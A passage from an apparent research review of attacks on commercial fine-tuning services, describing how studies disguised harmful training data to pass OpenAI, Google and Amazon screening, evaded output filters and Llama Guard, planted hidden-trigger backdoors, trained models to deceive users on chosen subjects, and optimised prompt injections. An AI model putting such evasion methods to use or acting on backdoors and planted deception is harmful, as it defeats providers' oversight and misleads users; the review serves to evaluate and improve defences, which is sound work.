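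Kazdan and colleagues showed in early 2025 that harmless data could get past the evaluation too. They trained GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on 1,000 examples each, for about $85, and used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to 300 requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 8.6% to 57% for GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and paid a bug bounty for it.

The requests were in plain English, so an evaluation with similar requests should have had a good chance of catching the GPT-4o model. The study doesn't establish why OpenAI's evaluation missed it. Three older attacks that used harmless data no longer worked on GPT-4o. Models tuned on that data gave harmful responses at rates between 1.3% and 6%, below the untuned model's 8.6%. Kazdan and colleagues take this as a hint that OpenAI had quietly begun to moderate fine-tuned models more strictly.

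*Invisible Safety Threat* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that disguised harmful data for fine-tuning GPT-4.1 passed OpenAI's checks. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmful-answer rate of 70.2% for GPT-4.1 after training on harmless data.

### Output filters

Halawi and colleagues also tested an output filter, using GPT-4 as a stand-in for a provider's own filter. GPT-4 flagged 4.2% of the answers as harmful while they were still disguised.

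That number understates what the filter could detect. GPT-4 could also mark an answer as unclear, and according to Davies and colleagues it did so for 91.1% of the disguised exchanges. A filter that also blocked unclear answers would have stopped nearly all of them.

Davies and colleagues built a filter on this principle from o1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It flagged exchanges that broke OpenAI's rules or only looked suspicious. When they retrained GPT-4o with two versions of Halawi and colleagues' method, the filter or the model's own refusals blocked 66% to 77% of the test questions. The filter was much less effective against Davies and colleagues' own datasets, whose exchanges look ordinary. Models trained on those datasets still answered 82% to 100% of the questions correctly with the filter running.

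A filter for suspicious text can also block honest customers who fine-tune models to write unusual things. Halawi and colleagues raise the same objection to rejecting training data merely because it looks abnormal. They say a provider would have to define normal data without excluding legitimate uses.

The researchers also tried using the fine-tuned model itself as a filter, since it can read the disguised text. When they asked it to judge its own disguised answers, it marked 99.2% as harmful. An attacker who expected this check could defeat it by also training the model to refuse such questions or to answer them falsely.

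Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier published by Meta, did no better against a good disguise. Wan and colleagues tested it on exchanges with four fine-tuned models. It rated every disguised exchange as safe, but after the researchers removed the disguise, it rated more than 90% of them as unsafe.

When attacks used harmless training data, the model answered in plain English, and Llama Guard's effectiveness depended on the attack. Kazdan and colleagues applied it to the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It cut the rate of harmful answers from 73% to 11% for an older attack, but only from 56% to 47% for their new one.

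These filters show what a provider could achieve, but they may be better or worse than the ones providers actually run. One small sign of a real filter at work is an answer from Kazdan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o, which breaks off at the words "Content moderated" just where the harmful part would have begun. If OpenAI's filter did this, it stopped some answers, but the model still reached 57%.

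### An AI agent that examines the whole job

The best defense so far is the auditing agent mentioned earlier, which doesn't judge examples one by one. Egler and colleagues, two of whom worked at AI companies, built it on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read training examples, get a summary of the entire file, question the model, and run a standard test of harmful requests. It could also adapt that test to anything odd it found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

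The agent audited the eight attacks and five harmless jobs 20 times each, all of which had passed OpenAI's checks. With a score of 9 or 10 counted as an alarm, it detected the attack in 90 of the 160 audits of attacks (56.2%), and its false-positive rate was 1%. It caught every attack at least once, including two versions of Halawi and colleagues' method. For those two, it learned to read the disguise from the training file, asked the model harmful questions disguised the same way, and got harmful answers.

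The false-positive rate is the less certain of the two figures because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. A real service would receive thousands of different files, many of them more unusual than the data used to train these five models.

The result also depends heavily on the score at which the provider raises an alarm. If only a score of 10 counts, the one false alarm disappears, but the detection rate drops to 6.2%. Using several audits per job made the agent more consistent. When an eleventh agent reviewed ten separate audits and then investigated further, it caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false positives, even though it had fewer tools. A single agent with the same reduced set of tools caught 5.6% with no false positives.

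Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified. A model that Egler and colleagues had trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Such a high score is a useful warning to a customer who has accidentally damaged a model's refusals. It still counts as a mistake in the experiment, so the published rates may understate how sensible the agent's judgements were.

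The eight attacks did not include Davies and colleagues' method, although Egler and colleagues list that kind of data among the hardest to detect. The agent has therefore not been tested against the attack that best shows why a provider should look at the whole file. An agent with access to the whole file may still miss a faint pattern in it.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. A simple audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average. For the smallest jobs, an audit can cost more than the training. Yoon and colleagues paid about $0.30 and $0.10 to train two small models, and $1.70 for each of two larger ones.

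The data from Yoon and colleagues is also harder to recognise as an attack. They asked five recent AI models to look for hidden malicious intent in several harmless datasets. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged three older datasets every time. Four of the five models never flagged the new data, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged it 8% of the time. The examples resemble what a real customer might submit to stop a chatbot from refusing harmless questions.

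These reviewers read only the training data. An agent that also questioned the trained model would have a better chance of catching disguised harmful data, because the damage shows in the model's answers to harmful requests. A provider can withhold such a model without knowing whether the customer meant any harm.

Providers could also inspect the model's internal states, which outsiders can't do with a hosted service. Halawi and colleagues suggested this in 2024 but had no access to GPT-4's weights. *CANARY* (2026) compares a model's internal states before and after training, on the grounds that harmful fine-tuning leaves traces in them before it shows in the model's answers.

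*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) needs no such access and compares the original and fine-tuned models' answers on a fixed list of tasks. An attacker can evade it by choosing a task not on the list. It also has trouble separating harmful changes from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, because every customer's data is supposed to change the model.

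## What happened when one team tested several providers?

Most of the attacks described so far were on OpenAI's service, though Kazdan and colleagues also attacked Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock. The widest test is *Jailbreak-Tuning*, published in July 2025 by Murphy and colleagues, a team led from the nonprofit FAR AI. It covers nine models across OpenAI's service, Google's Vertex AI and Bedrock. All seven models the team tested in full scored close to the maximum for harmfulness.

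### Nine models on three services

The researchers submitted files of mostly harmless examples mixed with some openly harmful ones. They tried several forms of harmful example and questioned each trained model in the same form as the harmful examples in its file. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, which range from 0 to 1, for the most damaging form.

| Service | Tested in full | Tested in part | Highest score | Screening of training data |
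|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4 | 0.8 or more | Yes |
| Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8 or more | No |
| Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | None | 0.8 or more | Yes |

The team also ran several strong published jailbreaks on the original models to see whether an attacker could do as well with a prompt alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 on all of them, and the other models scored below 0.5. Fine-tuning was therefore much more effective than these prompts, although the team ran each jailbreak only once and some work better with repeated attempts.

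The form of the harmful training examples greatly affected the results. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on the plainest form and 0.7 or more after training on another form whose content was no more harmful. A tester who tried only the plainest form would have reported that GPT-4o's safeguards partly held.

Training GPT-4.1 to stop refusing took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time. After training, three of the four OpenAI models tested in full did about as well as before on 570 questions from the MMLU exam, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability. The researchers gave this exam only to OpenAI's models, so it's less clear how much ability the Gemini and Claude models kept.

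The evidence is thinnest for GPT-4, which the team only partly tested because of the cost. In one set of runs that used fewer harmful examples than the main test, GPT-4 scored between 0.03 and 0.06 after training on the plainest form and between 0.20 and 0.55 after training on the others. The pattern is the same as for the newer models, but these scores are well below the maximum.

### What a score near 1 means

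StrongREJECT's judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is. *GuidedBench* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate jailbreaks, gives the formula as the average of the two ratings, set to zero if the model refused. After rescaling the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the score for one answer is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\cdot\frac{(c-1)+(s-1)}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, $c$ is the convincingness rating, and $s$ is the specificity rating. An answer rated 4 and 5 scores 7/8, or 0.875. The model's score is the average over all the requests.

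One GPT-4 run shows why a refusal has to override the ratings. The model refused 94.8% of the requests, but its replies still averaged 4.43 out of 5 for convincingness, so most of them were convincing refusals. Because refusals override the ratings, its overall score was 0.03.

Since no answer can score more than 1, a model with an average of 0.8 must have answered at least 80% of the requests. If it answered all of them, its two ratings averaged 4.2.

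*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the test, explains why the score includes quality. Jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to make its answers worse, and older automatic judges significantly overstated how well such jailbreaks worked. StrongREJECT's scores matched human ratings at least as closely as the other automatic judges' scores did. Dillon Bowen co-wrote both that paper and *Jailbreak-Tuning*, so the test wasn't entirely independent of the team, but OpenAI has also used it in its safety reports.

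The scale is least informative near the top, where all these models scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which are to err towards higher ratings and to give a 5 when unsure between 4 and 5. Good answers and very good ones will therefore often get the same score. The judge also doesn't check whether an answer is correct or complete, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

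The same group reported this problem five months earlier in an interim report, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). It describes a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek R1, an open model that normally reasons before it answers. The fine-tuned model scored above 93% and refused only 1.7% of the requests, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers had become much worse. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a model has stopped refusing, but weaker evidence that its answers would help a criminal.

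### The safeguards on each service

OpenAI's screening had improved since 2023. Murphy and colleagues report that the attacks published by Qi and colleagues and by Pelrine and colleagues no longer worked. But the new checks were easy to get past. Murphy's team hid its data less thoroughly than Halawi and colleagues had in 2024, yet made GPT-4 significantly more harmful than either version of the Halawi attack had.

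OpenAI's test of models after training could also have missed the damage if it used only plain questions, without the format used in training. The attack had little effect when the researchers questioned the trained GPT-4 that way.

Amazon's documentation shows that Bedrock screens customization jobs. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for a job that automated tests have flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's terms. It advises the customer to check the data against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the problem persists. The documentation does not state which company built the tests.

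Murphy and colleagues triggered this screening in two ways. Bedrock rejected the innocuous filler text that had worked with OpenAI, so they had to find a different filler. It also rejected jobs containing the plainest form of harmful example, so the paper has no Claude results for that form. Bedrock accepted jobs that used the new filler and other forms of harmful example, and Claude 3 Haiku lost its safeguards, as the other models had.

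Bedrock refused more of this team's submissions than OpenAI did, but one of those refusals was of harmless text, which an honest customer would consider a mistake. A classifier that flags more of everything isn't necessarily better at finding attacks. Comparing the two services would require sending the same harmful and harmless files to both and counting how many of each kind each service refused.

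Vertex AI had no such screening, so Murphy and colleagues could submit files containing only harmful examples, and the service trained on them. This is very direct evidence about Vertex AI's screening, but only for the first half of 2025.

Google offers filters for the answers on Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains how customers can set the thresholds at which some of these filters block a response, and notes that the filters don't directly change how the model behaves. An adjustable filter helps a company protect its own users from a model that misbehaves, but it is much less useful when the customer is the attacker, because an attacker has no reason to set a strict threshold.

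In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues complain that "developers barely seem to be even trying to defend their fine-tunable models". They argue that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on all three companies' models. This seems likely, since the answers in their highlighted attacks were in readable English. The high scores also imply that any filters the providers were running let most of the harmful answers through. The researchers add that such a filter wouldn't stop a more sophisticated attack, and the results for disguised answers in the previous section support this.

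### Google's two services

In early 2025, "Google's fine-tuning service" could mean either the Gemini API or Vertex AI, because customers could fine-tune Gemini models through both. The Gemini API is the usual name for the service behind Google AI Studio. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first models of that name, describes AI Studio as a free web tool in which a developer can get a key and start building quickly. It describes Vertex AI as a platform for businesses, with managed infrastructure and enterprise security and privacy settings.

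Murphy and colleagues tested Vertex AI. They warn in a footnote that the Gemini API had "substantially different safety behavior" and that results there might not match. They don't describe the difference, so their finding about screening can't be assumed to hold for the Gemini API, even though the same company ran both services and offered models from the same family on both.

The Gemini API has had no tunable model since Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025, according to a notice Google last updated that August, though the company planned to bring fine-tuning back. When *Jailbreak-Tuning* appeared in July, Vertex AI was the only one of Google's two services that still let customers tune a model.

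Part of the Vertex AI test can no longer be repeated either. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Persistent 404 "Publisher Model not found" error for gemini-1.5-flash in Vertex AI*, the platform stopped supporting all Gemini 1.5 models in late 2025. Google has since renamed the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the name now used in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*.

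### Why the scores don't rank the providers

Murphy and colleagues used statistics to compare methods of attack on each model, not to rank companies. For example, they found with 95% confidence that one family of methods was the most effective against GPT-4o and among the top two against Claude 3 Haiku. They did not make a similar comparison between OpenAI and Google or Amazon, and their data wouldn't support one.

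One reason is that Claude 3 Haiku's training file contained different filler text from the others, which can change the result. The researchers trained four other models with both fillers. Claude's filler generally made GPT-4o mini more harmful than the original filler did, but it made GPT-4o and the two Gemini Flash models less harmful. The size of the effect also varied a lot with the form of the harmful examples. Claude might therefore have scored higher or lower with the original filler, but Bedrock's refusal prevented the researchers from testing this.

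The models also differ in age and size. The team tested only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which AWS describes as Anthropic's most compact, while OpenAI offered several sizes and a newer generation. Susceptibility can also vary widely within one company. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more susceptible than Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same service and with the same data, so testing only one of them would have given a different impression of Google.

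The main comparison probably understates the danger on Vertex AI. To treat the models alike, the researchers gave the Gemini models the same mostly innocuous files that they needed to get past OpenAI's screening. Vertex AI had no such screening, so an attacker could submit files made up entirely of harmful examples. When the team did this, the score rose by around 0.5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, depending on the form, and by 0.1 to 0.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already near the ceiling.

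The team concludes from the gap between the two Gemini models that a provider can't keep the same screening threshold from one generation to the next if a newer model learns harmful behaviour from a smaller dose. The provider would have to measure how susceptible each model is and set the threshold accordingly.

### Acceptance and harm together

A harmfulness score describes a model that the attacker has already managed to obtain. To estimate the risk from an attempt, one also has to know how often the service stops it. If $a$ is the chance that a service accepts a job and releases the trained model, and $h$ is the harmful-answer rate of the models it releases, then

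$$\text{end-to-end risk} = a \times h$$

A refused job contributes nothing, because the attacker gets no model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two services both release models that answer 90% of harmful requests, but service A accepts 95% of harmful fine-tuning jobs and service B accepts 5%. The end-to-end risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, for service A and 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%, for service B. A paper that reported only the harmful-answer rate would make the two services look equally bad.

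Attackers can try again. If each attempt at service B had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who submitted 20 jobs would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one model. Real attempts aren't independent. The same file will probably get the same verdict twice, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this estimate suggests. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the provider notices a run of refused jobs and closes the account, a safeguard that a harmfulness score doesn't measure.

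*Jailbreak-Tuning* measures harm after acceptance and gives no acceptance rate for any service. The researchers adjusted their data until OpenAI and Bedrock consistently accepted it, so $a$ was close to 1 on all three services for the final files. For a file of only openly harmful examples, $a$ was also close to 1 on Vertex AI and presumably close to 0 on the other two. An unskilled attacker would therefore have succeeded on Vertex AI and probably failed on the other two, while a team that knew the literature succeeded on all three. Screening at OpenAI and Bedrock made the attack harder to prepare but did not make the final model any safer.

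A service can also accept a dataset for one model and refuse it for another. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the service had refused a dataset as unsafe for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in the data, even at a very strict setting. This is one person's account, and nobody else has seen the data, but it is consistent with Pelrine and colleagues' 2023 finding that screening was stricter for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. An auditor would need to measure acceptance separately for each model.

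### Other tests that reached Google

*Illusory Safety*, the interim report from February 2025, covered GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that each of the three developers let customers tune. Before training, Gemini had the highest StrongREJECT score, at 6%. Afterwards, all three scored above 80%. The training data differed between models even more than in the later paper, because the researchers gave Gemini only harmful examples and had to disguise them for the other two. The report is useful mainly because it shows the same findings at an earlier date. In February, Google's service was already accepting undisguised harmful data, and Bedrock was already refusing the original filler.

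In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart tested OpenAI's and Google's models for a different kind of harm. They trained four models on trivia questions, some with false answers, so that each would mislead users about one subject and stay accurate on the others. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had got the question right.

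| Model | Deceptive answers on the chosen subject | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

The Gemini models deceived less often, but the researchers used different training settings for each model and didn't optimise them, so this is no evidence that Google protected its models better. Both companies' services accepted the data, understandably, because a wrong answer to a trivia question contains nothing a content classifier would recognise as harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues doubt that screening can ever catch this kind of data, because it would have to check whether the answers are true. Adding safety examples wouldn't obviously help either, because the files already contained plenty of truthful answers.

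The researchers did run into one check at OpenAI, whose service tended to block datasets made up entirely of misleading ideological claims but let such claims through when they were mixed into a larger file of accurate data. They describe no comparable refusal by Google.

Training on misleading trivia also made GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro give more hateful and prejudiced answers to provocative questions, although the training file contained nothing offensive. The insecure code in the previous section had a similar effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. These averages use the worst of ten answers to each question, so they overstate what a user would typically see, but the researchers measured the original models the same way.

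In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) attacked the Gemini API without trying to train a harmful model. They used the figures that a fine-tuning service reports on training progress to search for better prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text that an AI system reads on someone else's behalf. Their injections succeeded 65.3% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82.0% against Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 27.5% and 42.5% for the handwritten ones they started from. Random changes alone reached 43.8% and 61.3%, so the training figures accounted for about 21 points of the gain in each case.

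None of the usual safeguards addresses this. The attacker never uses the fine-tuned model for anything harmful, and Labunets and colleagues say the provider couldn't have told their jobs from ordinary ones. They reported the problem to Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google narrowed the range of training settings Gemini API customers could choose. OpenAI had tightened one of the same settings around January, apparently for its own reasons, since the researchers hadn't sent it a report. Such restrictions make fine-tuning less useful to honest customers, who use the same settings to get good results from small datasets.

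It is unclear whether Google made the same change on Vertex AI. The researchers had earlier found its limits as loose as the Gemini API's were before the fix, but authorisation errors kept them from checking again in April. They could confirm the fix only on the Gemini API, where Google retired the last tunable model a month later.

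## Which safeguards can be reconstructed from the studies, and how surely?

When a service refuses openly harmful data, outsiders can be fairly sure that it screens uploads. When it accepts the data, they learn much less, because the service may have no screening, its screening may have missed these examples, or it may have flagged some of them and let the job through anyway. Most published attacks succeeded, so most of the evidence about safeguards is of this weaker kind.

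The table below gives the most reasonable conclusion for each service. "Reported absent" means that researchers tested for a safeguard and concluded that the service didn't have it. "Unknown" means that a safeguard may have been running where customers couldn't see it. The months show when the papers appeared, and the tests took place earlier. For example, Halawi and colleagues gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice, so their June 2024 paper describes the service as it was in March or before.

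Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on disguised harmful data. The resulting models had a backdoor. They answered more than 95% of harmful test requests under a hidden condition and about 2% otherwise. Li and colleagues tried each request five times and counted it as answered if any response was fully harmful, so the rates would probably have been lower with a single try.

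| Service and models | Safeguard | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Training-data screening | Announced, but let openly harmful data through | Qi and colleagues, October 2023; Pelrine and colleagues, December 2023 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Training-data screening | Let openly harmful data through at first; reported present from December 2023 | Zhan and colleagues, November 2023; Pelrine and colleagues, December 2023; Halawi and colleagues, June 2024 |
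| OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Training-data screening | Reported present | Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025; *Jailbreak-Tuning*, July 2025; Li and colleagues, October 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | Post-training safety evaluation | Unknown; none stopped the models in these studies | Qi and colleagues, October 2023; Pelrine and colleagues, December 2023 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and later | Post-training safety evaluation | Reported present | Bowen and colleagues, 2024; OpenAI's guide, mid-2026 |
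| OpenAI, all models | Added safety examples | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Output filter | Unknown, with one possible trace | Kazdan and colleagues, February 2025 |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | Training-data screening | Reported absent | Murphy and colleagues, February 2025; *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Vertex AI), July 2025 |
| Google, Vertex AI | Output filter | Documented and adjustable; effect on fine-tuned models unknown | Google Cloud's documentation |
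| Google, Gemini API | All | Unknown | *Jailbreak-Tuning* notes only that its safety behaviour differed, July 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude 3 Haiku | Training-data screening | Reported present | Murphy and colleagues, February 2025; *Jailbreak-Tuning*, July 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude 3 Haiku | All others | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI models | Screening and post-training safety evaluation | Documented, but not tested in these studies | Microsoft, by January 2025 |

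The table leaves out safeguards that researchers mentioned but didn't test. Kazdan and colleagues write that providers such as OpenAI and Google filter fine-tuning data, but they attacked only OpenAI's and Amazon's services. In the same month, Murphy and colleagues reported that Google did not block harmful training data, after submitting 5,000 openly harmful examples to fine-tune Gemini. Their test is better evidence about Google than a general remark about the industry.

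Inferences about output filters need similar care. Halawi and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, already filtered requests and answers. But those are finished products for the public, and a company that filters its own chatbot might not apply the same filter to a customer's fine-tuned model.

### How many flagged examples sink a job?

The studies agree that OpenAI screened training data for GPT-4 and later models, but they describe its refusal rule in two ways. According to Halawi and colleagues, OpenAI rejects a dataset if its moderation model flags any row, and Li and colleagues also call the policy "zero-tolerance". Davies and colleagues, however, quote OpenAI's documentation, in which the reason for refusal is "too many examples" that violate its policies. Kazdan and colleagues describe the same rule. They note that OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold,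 so in their own experiments they assumed a file would be blocked if more than 15% of its examples were flagged.

OpenAI may have changed the rule. Halawi and colleagues ran their tests before the others, so the company could have started by refusing any flagged file and become more tolerant later. But that wouldn't explain what Li and colleagues wrote in October 2025. That month, a customer posted OpenAI's refusal message in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, with the same "too many examples" wording that Davies and colleagues had quoted in February.

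The rule could also differ between models. This might explain differences between the study by Halawi and colleagues, which used GPT-4, and the later studies, but not differences among the later ones, because Davies, Kazdan and Li and their colleagues all fine-tuned GPT-4o.

The most likely explanation is that some of the researchers misread what they saw. OpenAI's screening flagged 99% of the plain harmful data from Halawi and colleagues. Any sensible rule would refuse such a file, so the refusal doesn't show what the threshold is. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI blocked their early attempts, but not how many examples it had flagged. Neither paper describes submitting a file with exactly one flagged example, the test needed to show that one is enough. However, Halawi and colleagues worked closely with OpenAI and may have learned the rule from the company.

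OpenAI's refusal message may partly reconcile the accounts, because it gives two possible grounds for rejecting a file. Either the file contains too many violating examples, or it "attempts to create model outputs" that violate the policies. The second ground specifies no number, so a single very serious example might be enough, or OpenAI might judge the file as a whole. Researchers whose file failed on the second ground could easily conclude that OpenAI tolerates no flagged examples.

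In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues submitted a file of just ten openly harmful examples to fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI's service rejected it. If OpenAI had allowed ten flagged examples in every file, it could not have rejected this one for the number of flags alone. Any allowance at that time must therefore have been smaller than ten or have depended on the size of the file.

It is also unclear what makes the screening flag an example. Davies and colleagues used the same questions about explosives in several files. OpenAI's service accepted two files that used the questions in harmless tasks, but flagged the questions in a disguised form taken from earlier work. The researchers suspect the screening reacted to dangerous words with no explanation around them. OpenAI can't simply have been counting dangerous words, because the accepted files contained the questions in full.

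Based on which of their own files passed screening, Li and colleagues hypothesize that the model a customer wants to fine-tune also screens the customer's data. This would explain why OpenAI sometimes accepts a file for one model and refuses it for another, but so would a separate threshold for each model. The hypothesis also doesn't fit OpenAI's August 2023 announcement, which described a GPT-4 system screening the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

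### What an accepted file implies

The refusal rule matters because it determines how much an accepted file reveals about the classifier. Suppose the screening flags each harmful example with probability $d$, independently of the others, and the service tolerates up to $k$ flags in a file of $m$ harmful examples. The chance that it accepts the file is then

$$P(\text{accepted}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, d^{\,j}\,(1-d)^{m-j}$$

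Each term is the probability of exactly $j$ flags. The higher the detection rate $d$, the less likely the service is to accept the file. At some value of $d$ the chance of acceptance falls to 5%, and an accepted file rules out any higher rate with 95% confidence.

If a single flag sinks the job, then $k = 0$ and the formula shrinks to $(1-d)^m$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

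which is about 3% for a file of 100 examples. Qi and colleagues got exactly such a file accepted in 2023. Under a one-flag rule, OpenAI's screening must therefore have caught fewer than about 3% of examples like theirs, which would make it nearly useless against openly harmful data. If OpenAI refused a job only above 10 flags, the same acceptance is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 16%. With the 15% threshold that Kazdan and colleagues assumed, the limit is about 22%. So the same accepted file could mean that the classifier was almost blind, or that it caught one harmful example in five and OpenAI chose to ignore the flags.

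OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the same 100 requests and 21 of the answers. OpenAI accepted the file, so it must have used a more lenient classifier than this tool at the same settings, or tolerated at least 17 flags in a file of 100.

Qi and colleagues write that OpenAI's screening flagged none of their examples, but they couldn't have known this just from their file being accepted. A customer learns that a file has passed, but not how many of its examples were flagged.

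The case from Kazdan and colleagues also suggests that the fine-tuning service doesn't reject a file over a single flagged example. The public tool flagged about 10% of the data they got accepted for GPT-4o, or roughly 100 examples in a file of 1,000. The service could have a one-flag rule only if its own classifier flagged none of these.

For Google, the conclusion hardly depends on how many flags it takes to stop a job. Google accepted 5,000 openly harmful examples from Murphy and colleagues. If a single flag would have stopped the job, the screening's detection rate was at most 0.06%. If Google tolerated flags on a tenth of the file, the rate was still no more than about 11%. Screening this weak is little different in practice from no screening, so "reported absent" is a fair description.

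All these limits assume that the classifier judges each example independently. That is too optimistic, because a classifier that misses one request about fraud will probably miss similar ones. Suppose Qi and colleagues' 100 examples had fallen into 10 groups, and the classifier either caught or missed each group as a whole. The file would then be no more informative than one with 10 examples, and the limit under a one-flag rule would rise from 3% to 26%. The limits also don't apply to other kinds of harmful data, since a classifier could miss nearly every request about fraud and still catch most threats of violence.

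Testing a controlled series of files could show where the threshold lies, but there is little time left to do it. OpenAI says the platform is no longer open to new users. The forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes a company notice that existing active customers can run new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

### Did OpenAI block the GPT-4 data or not?

Pelrine and colleagues found that certain training data was blocked and concluded that OpenAI had removed the vulnerability. Zhan and colleagues found that the same data still passed after OpenAI's mitigations.

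The order of publication suggests that OpenAI tightened its screening between the two tests. The first paper appeared in November 2023. The second appeared that December and cites some references last checked on the 14th.

However, both statements are dated only "the time of writing" or "this writing", and both papers seem to have later versions. Davies and colleagues list each under 2024. If Zhan and colleagues added their remark in a revision, they may have written it after Pelrine and colleagues found the data blocked, and the simple answer would fail. This seems less likely, because by early 2024 OpenAI's screening was flagging 99% of the plain harmful data from Halawi and colleagues, and it would be odd if the same screening still accepted several hundred openly harmful examples for the same model.

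Zhan and colleagues say that OpenAI now filters "certain input prompts that are harmful", which makes it harder to remove the protections by fine-tuning. These could be prompts in the training file or requests to the finished model. If OpenAI at first filtered only requests, that would explain why the training examples still passed, and the screening that Pelrine and colleagues ran into would have been a separate, later change.

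The two teams might also have had different kinds of accounts. Zhan and colleagues worked as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, and the company may have applied looser checks to invited testers. Neither paper mentions such an exception.

A change between November and December is still the best explanation, and the table is based on it. For GPT-4, then, a single month can separate "accepted" from "refused", so a paper that gives only the year of its test may not help much in working out when a safeguard was in place.

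### Why did some fine-tuned models score below the original?

The three older methods that Kazdan and colleagues tried on GPT-4o seemed to strengthen its refusals, whereas fine-tuning usually weakens them or leaves them roughly unchanged. The harmful-answer rates were 6%, 4.3% and 1.3%, compared with 8.6% for the original model. Kazdan and colleagues suspect stricter moderation of fine-tuned models, but other explanations are possible.

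The evidence is weaker than it looks because each rate comes from only 300 requests. The rates correspond to about 26 harmful answers for the original model and 18, 13 and 4 for the others. The drop from 26 to 18 could easily be chance, the drop to 13 is borderline, and only the drop to 4 is clearly too large to be chance. The paper prints margins of error of a third of a percentage point or less beside the three lower rates, but these can't be right for 300 requests, because the standard error at a rate of 6% is about 1.4 points.

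Kazdan and colleagues write that the cost of fine-tuning kept them from testing other attacks on commercial models, but a table in the same section reports results for these attacks on GPT-4o. The statement about cost may be left over from an earlier draft. They don't explain how they ran these tests, including whether they used the same system prompt for the original and fine-tuned models. In the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system prompt alone changed the harmful-answer rate by several points.

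If the drop is real, an output filter could have caused it. In Kazdan and colleagues' tests on a small open model, a ready-made filter stopped most harmful answers from an older attack but few from their new one. A similar filter at OpenAI would produce the pattern they found, with very low rates for the older methods and 57% for the new one.

OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by adding safety examples during training. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to a small file with no overtly harmful content, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate fell from 87.3% to 13.0%. One of Kazdan and colleagues' datasets uses the same idea as that file, and it produced the lowest rate, 1.3%.

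OpenAI could also have changed how it runs the fine-tuned model. Kazdan and colleagues tried a defence in which the original model writes the opening of each answer and the fine-tuned model continues it. On two open models, this cut the harmful-answer rates of older attacks to between 10% and 17%, but the team's new attack still reached 29% and 48%.

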